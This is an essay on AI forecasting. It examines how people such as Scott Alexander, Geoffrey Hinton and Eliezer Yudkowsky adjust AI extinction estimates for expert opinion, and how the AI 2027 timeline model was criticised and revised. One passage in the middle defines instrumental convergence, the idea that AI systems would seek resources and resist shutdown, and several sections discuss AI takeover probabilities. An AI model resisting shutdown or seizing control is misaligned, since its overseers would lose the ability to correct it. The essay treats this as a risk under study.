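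The first theory explains where a number comes from, but not why anyone should trust it. The second treats all dissenters alike, even though experts on the moon landing have physical evidence, while the tournament's participants were guessing about something unprecedented. Alexander could consistently tell people to defer only where experts can check their answers. Under that rule he wouldn't have to adopt the experts' number, but he would still need a reason to believe his own.

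He moved to between 20% and 25%. He thought the tournament could justify at most 5%, or 5% to 10% after allowing for later AI advances. If we treat his new estimate as a weighted average of his earlier 33% and the 10%, he gave himself between 43% and 65% of the weight and the 169 participants the rest.

One of Alexander's reasons for not lowering his estimate further was that his mind, as he describes it, threatened to go on strike. This shows how strong his conviction was, but not whether he should have trusted it. His better reason came from Peter McCluskey, the worried superforecaster who had taken part in the debates and described them. Alexander felt tempted to defer to "experts" in the abstract, but less so when he heard their arguments, which he had met before and thought poor.

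Yudkowsky's account of authority would support this if Alexander had seen the arguments in full, but he had a summary. It came from a participant who shared his worries and had met only a small fraction of the other participants. Alexander had also once decided that his sense of being convinced was worthless when the subject was ancient history. He needs some reason to think it works better for AI. Years of following the subject might be one, but they don't give him a record of correct predictions about extinction.

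He ends by joking that in refusing to change his mind, he was following the example of the superforecasters and specialists, who had also refused to change theirs. Someone whose estimate was 90% or zero could give the same excuse.

In *My AI Opinions*, written in 2026, Alexander gives a similar figure for a slightly different event, a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, for example under a regime with abhorrent values. Together these come to 44%. A reader could fairly quote either 20% or 44% as his probability of AI "doom", and the gap between them is larger than the change he made after the tournament.

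He also thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before that point. He admits that this seems to require lowering the 20% to 12%, which would be right if a pause removed the danger and was equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds. He keeps it at 20% because pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and because a pause mostly delays the danger. But he concedes that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

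In 2026 Alexander also explains more clearly why expert opinion doesn't move him further on alignment. Most specialists who know the technical details are more pessimistic than he is, while ordinary AI experts, the general public and common sense are more optimistic. He gives the two sides about equal weight, so they cancel out. Because he can state this reason, a critic can dispute the weights.

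### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, a year after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In a question-and-answer session with METR that year, he said that he put the existential risk above 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave 10% to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". The higher figure is his independent impression, and the lower one is his all-things-considered belief.

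A participant in the online discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* recalls that in the same session Hinton said outreach and media appearances were the best way he could help. That may explain why he usually gives the public the lower number, 10% to 20%. Other people quote the higher one, as in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which presents "more than 50 percent" as Hinton's personal estimate and leaves out the lower number.

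His later statements stay near the lower figure. In an interview reported by Fortune, he said that the probability of AI taking over was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. In September 2026, the BBC asked him about a prediction that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but that he said nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate. His answer doesn't show whether the 10% was his own impression or a figure he had adjusted for other people's views.

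The following month, DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese article about a Guardian interview, reported that Hinton again gave a 10% to 20% chance, this time of extinction within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and wanted only to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

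Choosing a number because it sounds serious and credible is a reasonable way to warn people, but it makes the number less useful to forecasters. If Hinton chose 10% for that reason, averaging it with other forecasts gives a result that partly reflects how he communicates, as well as information about AI. Alexander's attachment to a number that sounds about right creates the same problem.

### Counting Adam twice

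A forecaster has a good reason to publish both numbers even if she has no message to convey. Suppose Charlie joins Adam and Beatrice, who disagreed about the oak tree. Adam thinks the tree is 80% likely to be an oak, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely. All three are equally good judges who formed their impressions independently, and they want to use the average, which is 53%.

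Adam states his 80% first. Beatrice averages it with her own 40% and says 60%. Charlie hears 80% and 60%, adds his own 40%, and takes the average of the three, which is 60%. Beatrice has done nothing wrong, but Charlie has treated her 60% as her impression, although half of it was Adam's. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the three impressions, he has calculated:

(*A* + (*A* + *B*)/2 + *C*)/3 = *A*/2 + *B*/6 + *C*/3

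Adam therefore gets half of the weight and Beatrice only a sixth, when each should get a third.

The error doesn't go away as more people join. Suppose seven others arrive one at a time, each with an impression of 40%, and each averages it with all the numbers stated so far. They will all say 60%. The ten impressions average 44%, but a listener hears one person say 80% and nine say 60%, and can't tell that nine of the ten privately think the tree is probably not an oak. If Adam had spoken last, he would have heard nine people say 40%.

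To prevent this, Beatrice can say "40%, or 60% after hearing Adam". Other forecasters can then include the 40% in an average, and someone who must act on her word alone can use the 60%. Interviewers can also ask for impressions directly. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety researchers to answer from their own models of the world as far as possible and to avoid deferring to others.

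Published lists of AI risk estimates rarely show whether each person's figure already takes other experts' views into account. *If Anyone Builds It* lists estimates of about 20% from Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, and 20% from Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. If they arrived at these figures partly by listening to Hinton or to each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimates also refer to different events. Paul Christiano, who once led safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gives 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI and 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future in that time. Everyone on the book's list had also signed a statement calling AI extinction risk a global priority, so the list can't show what AI scientists in general think.

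### A discount that its author withdrew

Moving from an impression to an all-things-considered belief requires some rule for weighing other people's opinions. One writer on the EA Forum tried two rules in two years and got very different answers. In 2025, the writer assigned probabilities to eleven claims that would each undermine the case for AI doom, such as that AGI is far off or that AI can't become a physical threat. The writer then multiplied the probabilities and got 37.5%.

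This estimate seemed far too high to the writer, who lowered it to 3.38% because earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters thought the risk was small, and the AI developers and government officials with the best information were not warning of danger.

In 2026, the same writer called this method completely wrong. Most earlier prophets of doom had been cranks or zealots, while some of the people warning about AI are leading scientists. Nobody could look back on an earlier human extinction, so the lack of one is weaker evidence than it seems. Insiders may also stay quiet about a danger because they fail to see it, fear for their careers or think the benefits are worth the risk. By then, many insiders had spoken out anyway, including over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who had called on the US government to help pace development.

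The writer still deferred to superforecasters, but reduced their weight from 80% to 60%. Their median forecast in a 2026 survey was a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The writer's own impression had risen to 42.22%, so the new estimate was:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

With the previous year's discount, the writer's new impression would have given an estimate of about 4.1%. Nearly all of the increase from 3.38% to 17.42% therefore came from a change in how much the writer deferred, rather than from developments in AI.

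The new rule is also sensitive to the choice of weight and averaging method, as the writer partly admits. The same formula gives 9% with the old weight of 80% for the superforecasters. Keeping the weight at 60% but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 5%.

The original discount probably double counts evidence too, this time making the risk look too low. The writer doesn't mention this. Multiplying adjustments is right only if they rest on separate evidence, but superforecasters probably think AI doom unlikely partly because earlier predictions of doom failed. Suppose each of the three reasons had divided the odds by 2.6, for a total of about 17. If all three reflected the same fact, the writer should have divided by 2.6 only once, which would have lowered 37.5% to about 19%.

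The table compares the adjustments.

| | Impression | After adjustment | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 2023 | 33% | 20–25% | 1.5 to 2 |
| Hinton, 2024 | Above 50% | 10–20% | At least 4 |
| The EA Forum writer, 2025 | 37.5% | 3.38% | 17 |
| The EA Forum writer, 2026 | 42.2% | 17.4% | 3.5 |

The impressions are fairly close together, but the adjusted figures range from 3% to 25%. These people disagreed more about how far to trust others than about AI, so the adjusted figures alone might make their disagreement about AI look stronger than it was.

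### Larsen's four grounds for deferring

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, thinks superforecasters' views on AI risk should make almost no difference to anyone's estimate. In 2026, he listed four main reasons to defer to people and argued that none applies to superforecasters on this question.

First, they may have a good record on the exact subject. A record in another field is weaker evidence, because people who are right in one field often have wild opinions in another. Larsen thinks superforecasters' record on AI is bad because they have repeatedly underestimated its progress on standard tests. He doubts they would have done better at predicting AI companies' revenue, though he knows of no systematic forecasts of it.

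Second, their field may select people for being right. Larsen would believe a mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics without following the proof, because mathematicians can check each other's work. He would trust philosophers and sociologists less, and he thinks becoming a superforecaster is a much weaker test than becoming a mathematician.

Third, they may keep making clear arguments that change his mind, which would justify trusting their conclusions even where he can't follow every step. Larsen has talked about AI with only a few superforecasters. He found them reasonable, but they knew little about the subject and mostly argued that new technologies rarely cause extinction.

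Fourth, they may be honest and much more intelligent than he is. He thinks superforecasters are no more exceptionally intelligent than people with perfect scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test.

One person who replied guessed that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they took the time to make enough forecasts. The same person pointed out that nobody would ask a superforecaster instead of a chess master for the best move in a chess game. Nobody knows whether long-term AI forecasts are more like chess or more like the geopolitical questions where superforecasters excel.

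The fullest defence of deference came from a commenter who accepted that the failed AI forecasts should count against superforecasters, but asked how much. The commenter argued that forecasting AI's effects requires knowledge of regulation and of how technologies spread, as well as of AI itself, and that nobody has a record in all of these. If we have little reason to defer to philosophers because nobody can check their answers, we have equally little reason to trust our own. The commenter thinks people often wrongly conclude that their own view should count for more when there is no clear expert.

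The tournament's early results can be used to estimate roughly how much a forecast should change. Suppose someone trusts the specialists and superforecasters equally, so she averages their estimates of 3% and 0.38% to get 1.7%. If she then gives the specialists three-quarters of the weight because they did better on AI progress, her estimate rises to 2.3%. Even trusting superforecasters much less does very little to justify an estimate of 20% or more, because the specialists' median was only 3%. Larsen's first reason also applies to people who share his worries, since nobody has a record of predicting extinction, and predicting test scores is a different subject.

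The same commenter called part of Larsen's case circular because Larsen uses his own ideas of good reasoning about AI to dismiss people who have different ideas. Larsen agreed that he was doing this but denied that it was a fault. He said that one proper reason to defer to people is that they make correct arguments, and that he can judge this only by using his own judgment. He added that he doesn't reject base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but thinks superforecasters have chosen the wrong comparison, because AI is more like a new, more intelligent species than an ordinary new technology.

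The charge is fair against Larsen's third ground, which would let an outsider dismiss any expert, the same problem we saw with Yudkowsky and the Bank of Japan. It doesn't apply to his first ground, because anyone can compare superforecasters' predictions with test results, whatever their own view of AI.

### Arguing from one model and acting on several

Larsen wants people to defer less in general and to say what they think based on their own models, even if this makes their statements less accurate on average. He argues that when everyone adjusts to everyone else, people produce fewer new ideas and can't justify their beliefs as clearly as the person who first had them. The example of the ten people looking at the oak tree shows one way this can happen.

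The commenter replied that communities can have groupthink even when every member reports their own view, because people's friends influence which objections they look for and how they weigh evidence. As a compromise, the commenter suggested arguing from your own model but letting your actions partly reflect the possibility that others are right. Alexander had considered something similar in 2023, when he suggested keeping his inside view estimate intact while acting on the outside view.

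Hinton does almost the opposite, since he usually tells the public the number that reflects other people's opinions. This makes sense if most of his listeners will hear from only one scientist and won't average several estimates. Other forecasters would learn more from his own figure, which is above 50%. The compromise also has a risk, because listeners may act on a number that the speaker wouldn't act on. A researcher who argues for 33% but plans her career around 10% should give the 10% figure to anyone who asks her for career advice.

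### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus joined the exchange with a simpler explanation for superforecasters' low estimates. In many conversations, the former employee had found that superforecasters knew almost none of the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in learning them. The former employee said that superforecasters would have to understand the arguments and be able to answer them in order to disagree.

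If this is right, their low estimates are weak evidence against the arguments. In Severin Field's 2025 survey, the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried, which gives this view some support. Only 21% of the 111 experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown.

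But someone can understand why an AI might resist shutdown without knowing the technical term for it. 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means many of those who didn't know the term still took the danger seriously. Field surveyed AI experts, not superforecasters, so his results are only indirect evidence about the people the Metaculus employee had met.

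More direct evidence about superforecasters points the other way. Another participant in the exchange noted that the company Good Judgment has published 17 superforecasters' reviews of a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project, most of them superforecasters, had studied the arguments for weeks, so unfamiliarity can't explain their low estimates.

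### Deferring to Yudkowsky

People who worry about AI can defer too much as well. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. In a recent essay, Yudkowsky had written as if extinction were virtually certain. Garfinkel put existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He thought the essay had alarmed many people despite containing few substantial arguments, which he took as a sign of how much they deferred to Yudkowsky.

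Garfinkel's case rests on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected that by 2010 nanotechnology would be powerful enough to destroy the world. In 2001, he thought his own small team would build an AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insight and writing an AI that could improve itself with little computing power. Progress in AI has since relied heavily on huge amounts of computing power and data.

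Yudkowsky explained each of these views forcefully, but a forceful explanation doesn't show how accurate a forecaster has been. Readers may not mark him down for being so forceful, since raters in the Good Judgment Project hardly penalised extreme confidence. He publishes his arguments at length so that people can judge them, and he doesn't ask anyone to defer to him. Garfinkel recommends reading the arguments.

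Garfinkel says that he selected Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full review would look better. This limits what the examples show, because a hostile reader could find embarrassing predictions by almost anyone who has published for 25 years. He replies that very few people in their early twenties decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone, then help found an organisation to prevent it. He also thinks that belief closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one.

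In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that many people have cleaner records only because they never made a bold claim. He thought that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident but had been among the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject, and that people should use his work to decide which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually original without being especially good at assigning probabilities, and that the first person to take a neglected theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

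Ngo also pointed out that comparing records is unfair if some people state their own impressions and others state what they believe after deferring. The second group will look better calibrated even if they have contributed nothing of their own, and if listeners then defer to them, original thinkers lose influence. This is a good reason for forecasters to label which kind of estimate they are giving, but the nanotechnology prediction was poor even as an impression.

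Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, thought the exact probability mattered more than Ngo allowed. His example was work to prevent extinction from a pandemic, which has lasting value only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 50% chance of AI doom halves the value of that work, a 95% chance divides it by 20, and a 99.99% chance divides it by 10,000. Ngo replied that people should give each coherent view of the world a share of their resources, and spend that share as someone who held the view would, rather than adopt anyone's probabilities directly. Shah answered that the size of each share would still matter, and that Garfinkel's examples were relevant to setting it.

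Neither Shah nor Ngo was sure what Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk was. Shah had heard secondhand that it was 99.99%, while Ngo guessed about 95% and suspected that the higher figure left out the chance that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later denied that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.999%, as Hinton had claimed, and called that degree of confidence insane. By Shah's calculation, someone deciding whether to fund pandemic prevention would value the work 500 times more if they put AI risk at 95% rather than 99.99%.

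After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not supported his main claim well enough, because he had never weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long study of the subject and his role in developing the arguments. He said he should have either defended the claim more fully or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable the estimates are. He still thought the mistakes showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

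## A published AI timeline model against expert panels, 2025 to 2026

To check Yudkowsky's record, Garfinkel had to search more than twenty years of his writing for predictions. The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, where Thomas Larsen works, are easier to check. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story, written by Scott Alexander, in which AI overtakes the best humans at nearly all mental work during 2027. It also released the computer model behind its dates and offered to pay people who found mistakes. The team is small and expects faster progress than most experts do, but it has explained its reasoning at great length.

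When the team began writing, the story's timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, according to his colleague Eli Lifland in a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By mid-2025, none of the authors had 2027 as their median, and they defended it only as a plausible year.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a later version of the model, explains why the team doesn't simply defer to experts. The experts disagree, most seem not to have thought much about when AGI will arrive, and their answers in a 2023 survey depended heavily on the wording. The team still gives other people's opinions some weight. For example, some researchers at AI companies expect automated AI research even sooner than the team does. The team counts this as mild evidence that it will come soon, since it would have good reason to doubt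 this if nobody at the companies expected it.

### From task length to a date

The model starts from measurements by METR, which gives software tasks to AI systems and times how long people take to do the same tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the longest such horizon at 1.5 hours as of 20 April 2026.

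The team then estimates how quickly the horizon doubles and how long it must become before AI qualifies as an automated coder. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the doubling time at four months and the necessary horizon at one year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 10.4 doublings from 1.5 hours. At four months each, those doublings would take about three and a half years, so the automated coder would arrive in autumn 2029.

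Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had used a doubling time of 5.5 months and a necessary horizon of three years. With those values, the same arithmetic gives autumn 2031, so the two changes move the date two years earlier. He shortened the doubling time mainly because of new measurements, but he shortened the necessary horizon because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

His actual median in April 2026 was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than this simple calculation gives. The full model also assumes that AI helps researchers build better AI and that later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. Both assumptions make the date earlier, while slower growth in computing power and staff makes it later.

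METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the team's model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one that controls whether doublings get easier can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters.

The model's next stage after the automated coder concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Once AI matches the best human researchers at this, it can improve itself without them. Progress then accelerates if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, it may fizzle out.

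| Input | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete now | METR's measurements |
| Doubling time | METR's measurements, and a judgement about which period to trust |
| Whether later doublings get easier | Judgement, backed by argument |
| Horizon needed for an automated coder | Judgement |
| How much AI already speeds up coding | Conflicting surveys and trials, and judgement |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | Mostly judgement |

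The team says that only some of its inputs rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Its website lets readers replace them with their own.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also say where their beliefs differ from the model's results. In December 2025, Lifland set his median for the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the automated coder was less than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model and moved his forecast later. Publishing both numbers solves the problem that Beatrice had with the oak tree, because others can tell how much of a forecast comes from the model.

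### What a hostile reader found

The most detailed criticism of the original model was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The physicist went through the code and called the model's basic structure highly questionable. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared.

The original model forecast a "superhuman coder", which had to be much faster and cheaper than human programmers as well as equally good. It started in 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, the time needed for *n* doublings is:

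**4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months**

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon in less than four years from any starting point. titotal points out that AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond, need a horizon of a trillion years, and still reach it before the end of 2029.

The table shows how this affects a disagreement between the two main forecasters. One thought a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of 1.5 months, while the other, Lifland, thought it needed ten years. The figures count working hours and leave out the time AI would take to become cheaper and AI's effect on research.

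| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

This disagreement makes a difference of more than two years if the doubling time is constant and eight months if doubling times shrink. The 10% was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, but the authors had neither explained why they chose it nor allowed for any uncertainty about it.

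titotal found other faults too. The formula for AI's effect on research implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated in the same document that AI tools had sped it up by only 3% to 30%. One argument for shrinking doubling times actually pointed the other way. The authors had also fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulations used dates they had chosen by judgement. And a graph that they had shared widely as their prediction did not come from the model at all.

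To show that the data could support very different forecasts, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's measurements, without endorsing any of them. On five of the curves, the superhuman coder arrived in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, and on the sixth it never arrived.

### What the authors changed and what they kept

Lifland replied the same day. He and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal $500. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, then added that it plausibly might.

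The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) reports how much the corrections changed the forecast. Fixing the error in the research speed-up delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the changes together, including some prompted by another paid critic and a few of the team's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. They lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

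The team kept the idea that doublings get easier, and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI much more capable than people would succeed at tasks of every length and so have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time could never produce. titotal finds an infinite horizon unreasonable because it seems to require tasks that would take a person forever. The team replies that the horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how difficult the task is in itself, so an AI that can do everything people can has an infinite horizon.

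The team's argument is a reason to expect doublings to become easier eventually, but it doesn't establish when. If they become easier only once AI can do ten-year tasks, this will hardly affect when an automated coder arrives.

As in the institute's two projects, neither side persuaded the other about AI's future. But this time the argument changed a forecast by more than two years, because a critic who rejected the conclusion could still find mistakes in the reasoning. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi says the way to get critiques this good is to post the wrong answer at length and then listen. The critic, titotal, benefited from publishing too. titotal had accused the forecasters of omitting an important input from their write-up, then found it there and apologised.

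Publishing so much can also mislead readers. titotal thinks that a gripping story and sophisticated-looking graphs led people to treat a weak model as serious research and base life decisions on it. Few readers would have checked the code. Raters in the Good Judgment Project tended to like long explanations whether or not the forecasts were accurate. For two months, readers of *AI 2027* would have had good reason to be impressed by how much it explained, but no easy way to know that part of the explanation was wrong.

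In the comments, someone asked titotal what better model people should use. Gregory Lewis, who wrote the defence of epistemic modesty, replied that titotal meant the work should not persuade anyone who didn't already believe its conclusion. Lewis said anyone who wanted to rely on models should use many of them, including some in which progress stalls, and give this one very little weight. Another commenter cited the economist Paul Samuelson's repeated predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's as evidence that a bad model can be worse than none.

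The authors reply that people can't avoid taking a view on when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to consider whether AGI might make the degree worthless, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. The authors agree with titotal's advice to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, but say it is hard to follow without rough probabilities. *The practical value of flawed models* similarly accepts titotal's technical points but says titotal is too confident about the philosophical conclusions. This is a reasonable defence of using a model with known faults, but it is less help to people who planned around the first version before anyone had found its faults.

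### A calculation that readers can redo

In August 2026, the team added a method that is easier to check. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two serious weaknesses in using the time horizon. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people strongly disagree about whether doublings get easier. The new method uses coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

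In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
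| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 3.5 months | Mid-2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

A reader who thinks Anthropic's employees exaggerate can use the bottom row, which adds two years to Kokotajlo's date. They couldn't make that correction if they had been given only "2028".

The old method, the uplift method and a third based on AI companies' revenue gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. But he chose the uncertain inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore some evidence, but much less than agreement between three forecasters working separately would be.

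Some of the reasoning also depends on deference. Kokotajlo's evidence pointed to a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he used five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher he respects thought it was longer. An outsider who averages Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. Since the authors explain this, she can at least allow for it.

### What the panel publishes

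Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its headline results are medians, but participants also give written rationales. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these and summarised why some participants expected fast progress and others slow. Most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

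These summaries help readers understand the range of opinion, but nobody can check the median in the way titotal checked the model, because it isn't the conclusion of any one argument. If one expert corrects a serious mistake in their rationale, there is no reason to expect the median to change much. This protects the panel from individual errors like the one in the team's code, but it also makes an error that many of the experts share hard to find.

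Outsiders can still check the questions because the Forecasting Research Institute published their exact wording, much as they could check the AI Futures Project's work because it published its code. In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. A 25% answer for rapid progress could mean a 25% chance that everyone will choose it, or near certainty that a quarter of them will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, objected to this question and to how much progress even the slow scenario assumed. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute revised its report and titotal published an explanation of the error.

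### An automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050

In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, while the panel's median for AGI, a very different event, was 2050.

| | Automated coder | AGI, in the panel's question |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Software engineering at a leading AI company | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
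| Standard | The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
| Availability | Inside one company | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Who must agree | Nobody in particular | More than half of the panel |
| Condition attached to the date | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | AGI arrives before 2100 |

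The last row affects how to read both dates, because the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and 2050 is the median year only if it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions. A footnote in the institute's post also gives a second, stricter definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the best humans and not just those at the 90th percentile.

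Until August 2026, the team had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. After noticing this, it stated explicitly that its dates are conditional on no such slowdown. Someone who expects strict regulation could give a much later date without disagreeing with the team about the technology.

The team also forecasts when AI will equal or surpass leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, a milestone much closer to the panel's definition of AGI. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. This suggests Kokotajlo expected AI to match top experts by about 2029, and Lifland by about 2032. Commercial availability, cost and the panel's agreement might add a few years, but most of the roughly two-decade gap seems to be a real disagreement.

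The two forecasts' ranges overlap even though their medians differ. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the automated coder would arrive after 2085. He has also said people should avoid plans that would fail badly if AGI takes a long time.

### The score so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the predictions for 2025 in their story *AI 2027* with what had happened. They concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the story's pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

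| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged within categories first, because almost half of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Without that step, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The authors also had to choose which of their own time horizon forecasts to grade. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the faulty graph that titotal had criticised. People who had seen only the graph had reason to think the authors had done badly on this measure.

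By August 2026, the authors put the pace at 70% to 90% of the story's. Part of the increase came from dropping some older predictions from the comparison, including the coding score they had missed by a wide margin. They said their biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI. China had also not combined its AI projects into a national effort, though it does in the story.

The forecasters graded themselves, which is a reason for some caution, but they published the individual predictions for others to check. They also admit that when they wrote the story, they overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. METR later ran a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

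So far, the panel has done worse on the one closely comparable measure. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert expected the first AI with an eight-hour horizon in 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

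The story looks too fast on the same measure. A typical run of the original model at the story's pace has a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To reach that from Mythos's result, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. At Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every four months, it would be about 12 hours by then, three and a half times the experts' forecast and a tenth of the story's. The authors' own medians were already later than the story's dates, so this would count more against the story than against what they believed.

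The panel's low forecast fits the 2022 tournament, where both experts and superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. Its experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

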